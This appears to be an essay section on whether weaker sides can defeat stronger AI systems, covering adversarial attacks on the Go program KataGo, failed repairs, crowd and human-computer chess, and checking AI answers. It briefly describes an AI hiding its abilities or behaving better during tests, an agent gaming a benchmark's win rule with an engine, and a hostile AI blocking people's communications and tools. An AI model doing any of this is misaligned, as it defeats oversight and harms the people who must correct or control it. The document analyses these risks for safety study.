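None of these cases isolates the effect of intelligence, because the stronger side's motive and effort differ so much between them. The cat and the emus did well against people who had little time or money for the problem, so they are poor evidence about a determined opponent. The gorillas' losses came from people with other aims and far greater resources, which makes them a poor guide to a machine that starts with almost nothing. People also still decide which AIs to build and what to connect them to, whereas gorillas never had such control over humans.

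## How weaker sides have beaten stronger ones

The emus of 1932 survived largely because Australia put so little effort into fighting them. But less skilled sides have also beaten opponents that were trying to win. The clearest case is in Go, where a program that loses to human amateurs learned to beat one of the strongest players in the world almost every time.

### A weak program that beats a strong one

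KataGo is a free Go program that learns by playing against itself. By 2022 it was the strongest one anyone could download, and far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it.

The attacker began with no knowledge of Go and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. To choose a move, the attacker used a copy of KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply. A program learns little if it loses every game, so the researchers began with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

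The attacker first found a weakness in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go finishes when both players pass. The attacker left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early. Human players would treat those stones as dead and award KataGo the game, but the stones still counted under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, so the attacker won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

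Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired version and found a deeper fault. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the ring as safe and loses all of it. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

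| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of its games when it examined 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

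The attacker is nevertheless bad at Go. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. The Elo formula can't describe this cycle because it assumes that advantages multiply, which would make the attacker even stronger against professionals than against KataGo. A single rating works well for ordinary chess and Go, but it can fail when a player trains against one particular opponent.

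People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

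KataGo was superhuman but not efficient relative to Pelrine, in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because he could predict one of its mistakes. Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo also depended on a move the program overlooked, but Lee found that move during the game, while Pelrine could exploit KataGo's mistake whenever he liked.

### Repairs that didn't last

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games against the repaired program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

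Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo usually uses. They then trained a new attacker against each defence.

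| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Practice on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three of these attackers used some form of the ring. Another attacker found a new fault, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and could not legally recapture at the crucial moment. Human players see the variations on the ring as much alike and can deal with any of them, but KataGo did not generalise from one to the next.

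The repairs did make attacks harder. One attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, but only 27% when it examined 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to block those the defender had already seen. Tseng and colleagues think a defender with a large enough collection of attacks to practise on might eventually become safe.

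### Where Go programs stand in 2026

These experiments tested programs from 2022 to 2024. According to KataGo's public log, the project released its first official version with transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them to generate training games in August. These networks are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. The log has no information on whether they still misjudge rings. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built had the same weakness, so the switch to transformers alone is no reason to assume that KataGo has lost it.

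A week before that release, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, apparently without using the ring. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he started each game with two extra stones, a lead of about 18 points that in theory gave him a 99% chance of winning. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Even so, most people in the Go world had thought one win would be a good result for him.

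Shin lost the first game badly and then won two by avoiding complicated fights. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a newspaper report on the second game, describes a disadvantage all human players have against programs like KataGo. When the program starts a fight or ignores a group that looks unsafe, people assume it has already worked out what to do, and they back down. That is usually sensible. But when KataGo ignores a ring of its own stones, it may have missed the danger, and an opponent who always backs down would never find out.

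### Practice against an opponent that doesn't change

The ring attack took the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics chip, spread over many chips. The attacker could lose any number of games, and the copy of KataGo it played against did not learn from them. Pelrine needed much less practice, but only because he could study the attacker's games. Jeffery Xiong also practised a lot before beating Leela at odds.

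In a war or a struggle for control of a company's computers, the weaker side could not practise its attacks without consequences. The opponent would notice some of the failed attempts and change its behaviour. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs could be defended in a similar way, by updating themselves while someone is searching for a weakness.

However, the rehearsals could take place earlier, because a company that builds an AI can attack a copy of it as often as it likes before giving the AI anything important to do. Any weakness it finds might remain useful for a long time, since the ring attack survived several rounds of repairs. After training only against KataGo, the attacker also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

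Such testing would be less informative about an AI that could tell a test from a real conflict. KataGo plays the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a more general system might hide its abilities or behave better during a test. It might also have improved by the time of the conflict, although KataGo's history suggests that some weaknesses persist through years of development.

An AI could use the same method against people, much as Leela's handicap programs did, and people would find it hard to remove the blind spots it found.

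### Kasparov against the World

When no single person is good enough to match a stronger opponent, many people can work together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

Four young players, among them the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, recommended moves to the World Team, and a grandmaster provided commentary. Other grandmasters published their own analysis, and volunteers ran chess programs. The team had more than a day to choose each move. Its size alone does not explain its strength, since Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters three years earlier.

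On the tenth move, the team played a queen move that had never appeared in a recorded game. Krush had found and analysed it and persuaded another adviser to recommend it, and it won 53% of the vote. She then kept a tree of the variations people suggested and the replies that refuted them, so that people didn't repeat one another's work. On the eighteenth move, the other three advisers recommended something else, but the voters followed Krush by 43% to 35%. They took her advice on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth.

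Voting by itself can make a group better or worse than its members. Suppose 101 people choose between two moves, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the better move looks wrong to most people, so that each has only a 40% chance of choosing it, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Strong players win partly by finding good moves that look wrong to most people. Voters who all read the same advice tend to make the same mistakes, so a larger crowd adds less than this calculation suggests.

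A group can do better if its members search separately and then share what they find. If 3,000 people look for a good move and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. But whoever finds it then has to convince the others. Krush's tree helped because anyone could follow a variation and look for a mistake in it.

So the World Team was probably much stronger than most of its members, but a single game can't show how strong it was. Kasparov moved first, which is an advantage, and sometimes consulted his assistants. The conditions also suited a large group. Each side had to wait for the other to move, whereas a conflict with an AI might allow no time for discussion. People resisting an AI would also have to hide their plans from it, which is difficult for thousands of people who don't know one another.

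### Amateurs with computers

Tools can change the result more than numbers do. In 2005 the chess server Playchess held its first "freestyle" tournament, in which players could consult anyone and anything, including chess engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and a partner, won under the name ZackS, although many people had expected grandmasters with engines to win. The amateurs' skill with chess software mattered more than being good at chess.

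The amateurs in ZackS used computers too, and contributed by deciding what to examine and whose advice to follow, so their result does not show that amateurs can outplay a machine on their own. Even in those early years, people didn't always win. The team behind Hydra, a powerful chess computer, won the second tournament in the series. In a similar event in 2017, with a $20,000 prize, an engine called Zor finished first and the best human-computer team came third.

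A person who corrects an engine's moves can stop being useful as the engine improves, even if the person's own skill stays the same. Suppose the person corrects 40% of the engine's mistakes but also spoils 2% of its good moves. If the engine makes mistakes in 10 positions out of 100, the person corrects four of them and introduces about two. If the engine makes a mistake in only one position out of 100, the person corrects 0.4 mistakes on average and still introduces about two, so the engine would do better alone.

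Kasparov said in 2017 that a team with the right human operator could still outperform the best machines. That may have been true of some operators, but the argument that people with tools can keep up with AI holds only if it is true of most operators and stays true for many years. Tools can still save the weaker side, as when modern rifles helped Ethiopia defeat an Italian army at Adwa. But the most useful tool against an AI would probably be another AI, and people would have to decide whether to trust it.

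### Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it

A weaker agent can use a stronger one without trusting it by asking for answers that can be checked. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, however clever or dishonest the person who found it was.

Computer-checked proofs extend this to problems that people can't solve. The author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no insight into the subject. If someone wrote an enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, a computer could check it far faster than people could. People would still have to make sure that the statement proved was really the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a far smaller job than following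 the proof.

A weaker agent is not always helpless when it can't foresee a stronger one's moves. Mathematicians can rely on the result of a proof that they could not have written in advance and that few of them may ever fully understand.

Many answers are harder to check than a proof. To be certain that a chess move wins, a player has to consider every reply, which can be as hard as finding the move. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, includes 20 Go positions in which the agent should be able to win. An engine checked the positions with repeated searches, but this does not prove that the recommended moves are the only ones that win.

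A checker also needs an exact description of the goal, and even "win a game of Go" is less exact than it sounds. In *CheatBench*, a Go game counts as won only if the opponent resigns, not if both sides pass or the agent reaches the limit of eight moves. The designers want to measure how well the agent itself plays, but the task doesn't explicitly forbid help from an engine, so an agent could use one to satisfy the rule for winning without doing what the designers wanted. The first attack on KataGo exploited a similar gap between the computer rules for scoring and what human players mean by winning.

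Outside games and mathematics, people often can't write down the goal. Nobody has an exact test for whether a plan would leave a country better governed in 20 years. A computer can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification includes everything its writers cared about. If people rely on their own judgement instead, the agent may be better at persuading them than they are at spotting errors in its answer. The listeners in the 2026 persuasion experiments could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

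Checking therefore protects people best when they ask for something narrow, such as a proof or a fix for a known software bug. It helps much less when they ask an AI what they should do, or try to work out what a hostile AI is planning, since an opponent has no reason to give them answers they can check.

### Does the weaker side always lose?

The weaker side does not always lose. An amateur repeatedly beat KataGo, a Go program that is a much stronger player overall, by exploiting a weakness in its play. He won even after giving it a large head start. Anyone who uses chess to argue that people would lose to a much more capable AI should also explain why that AI would have no similar weakness.

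The more modest claim that the weaker side usually loses if it has not prepared still holds. A capable opponent that understood how people might win could try to stop them, for example by blocking their communications or disabling their tools. But it can't deliberately protect a weakness it doesn't know about. KataGo, for example, predicted a win with near certainty while its opponent was surrounding the ring.

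Such a weakness helps people only if they find it in time. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but apparently no one exploited the ring until researchers trained a program to look for faults. In a conflict where one defeat would be final, discovering the weakness three years later would not help them.
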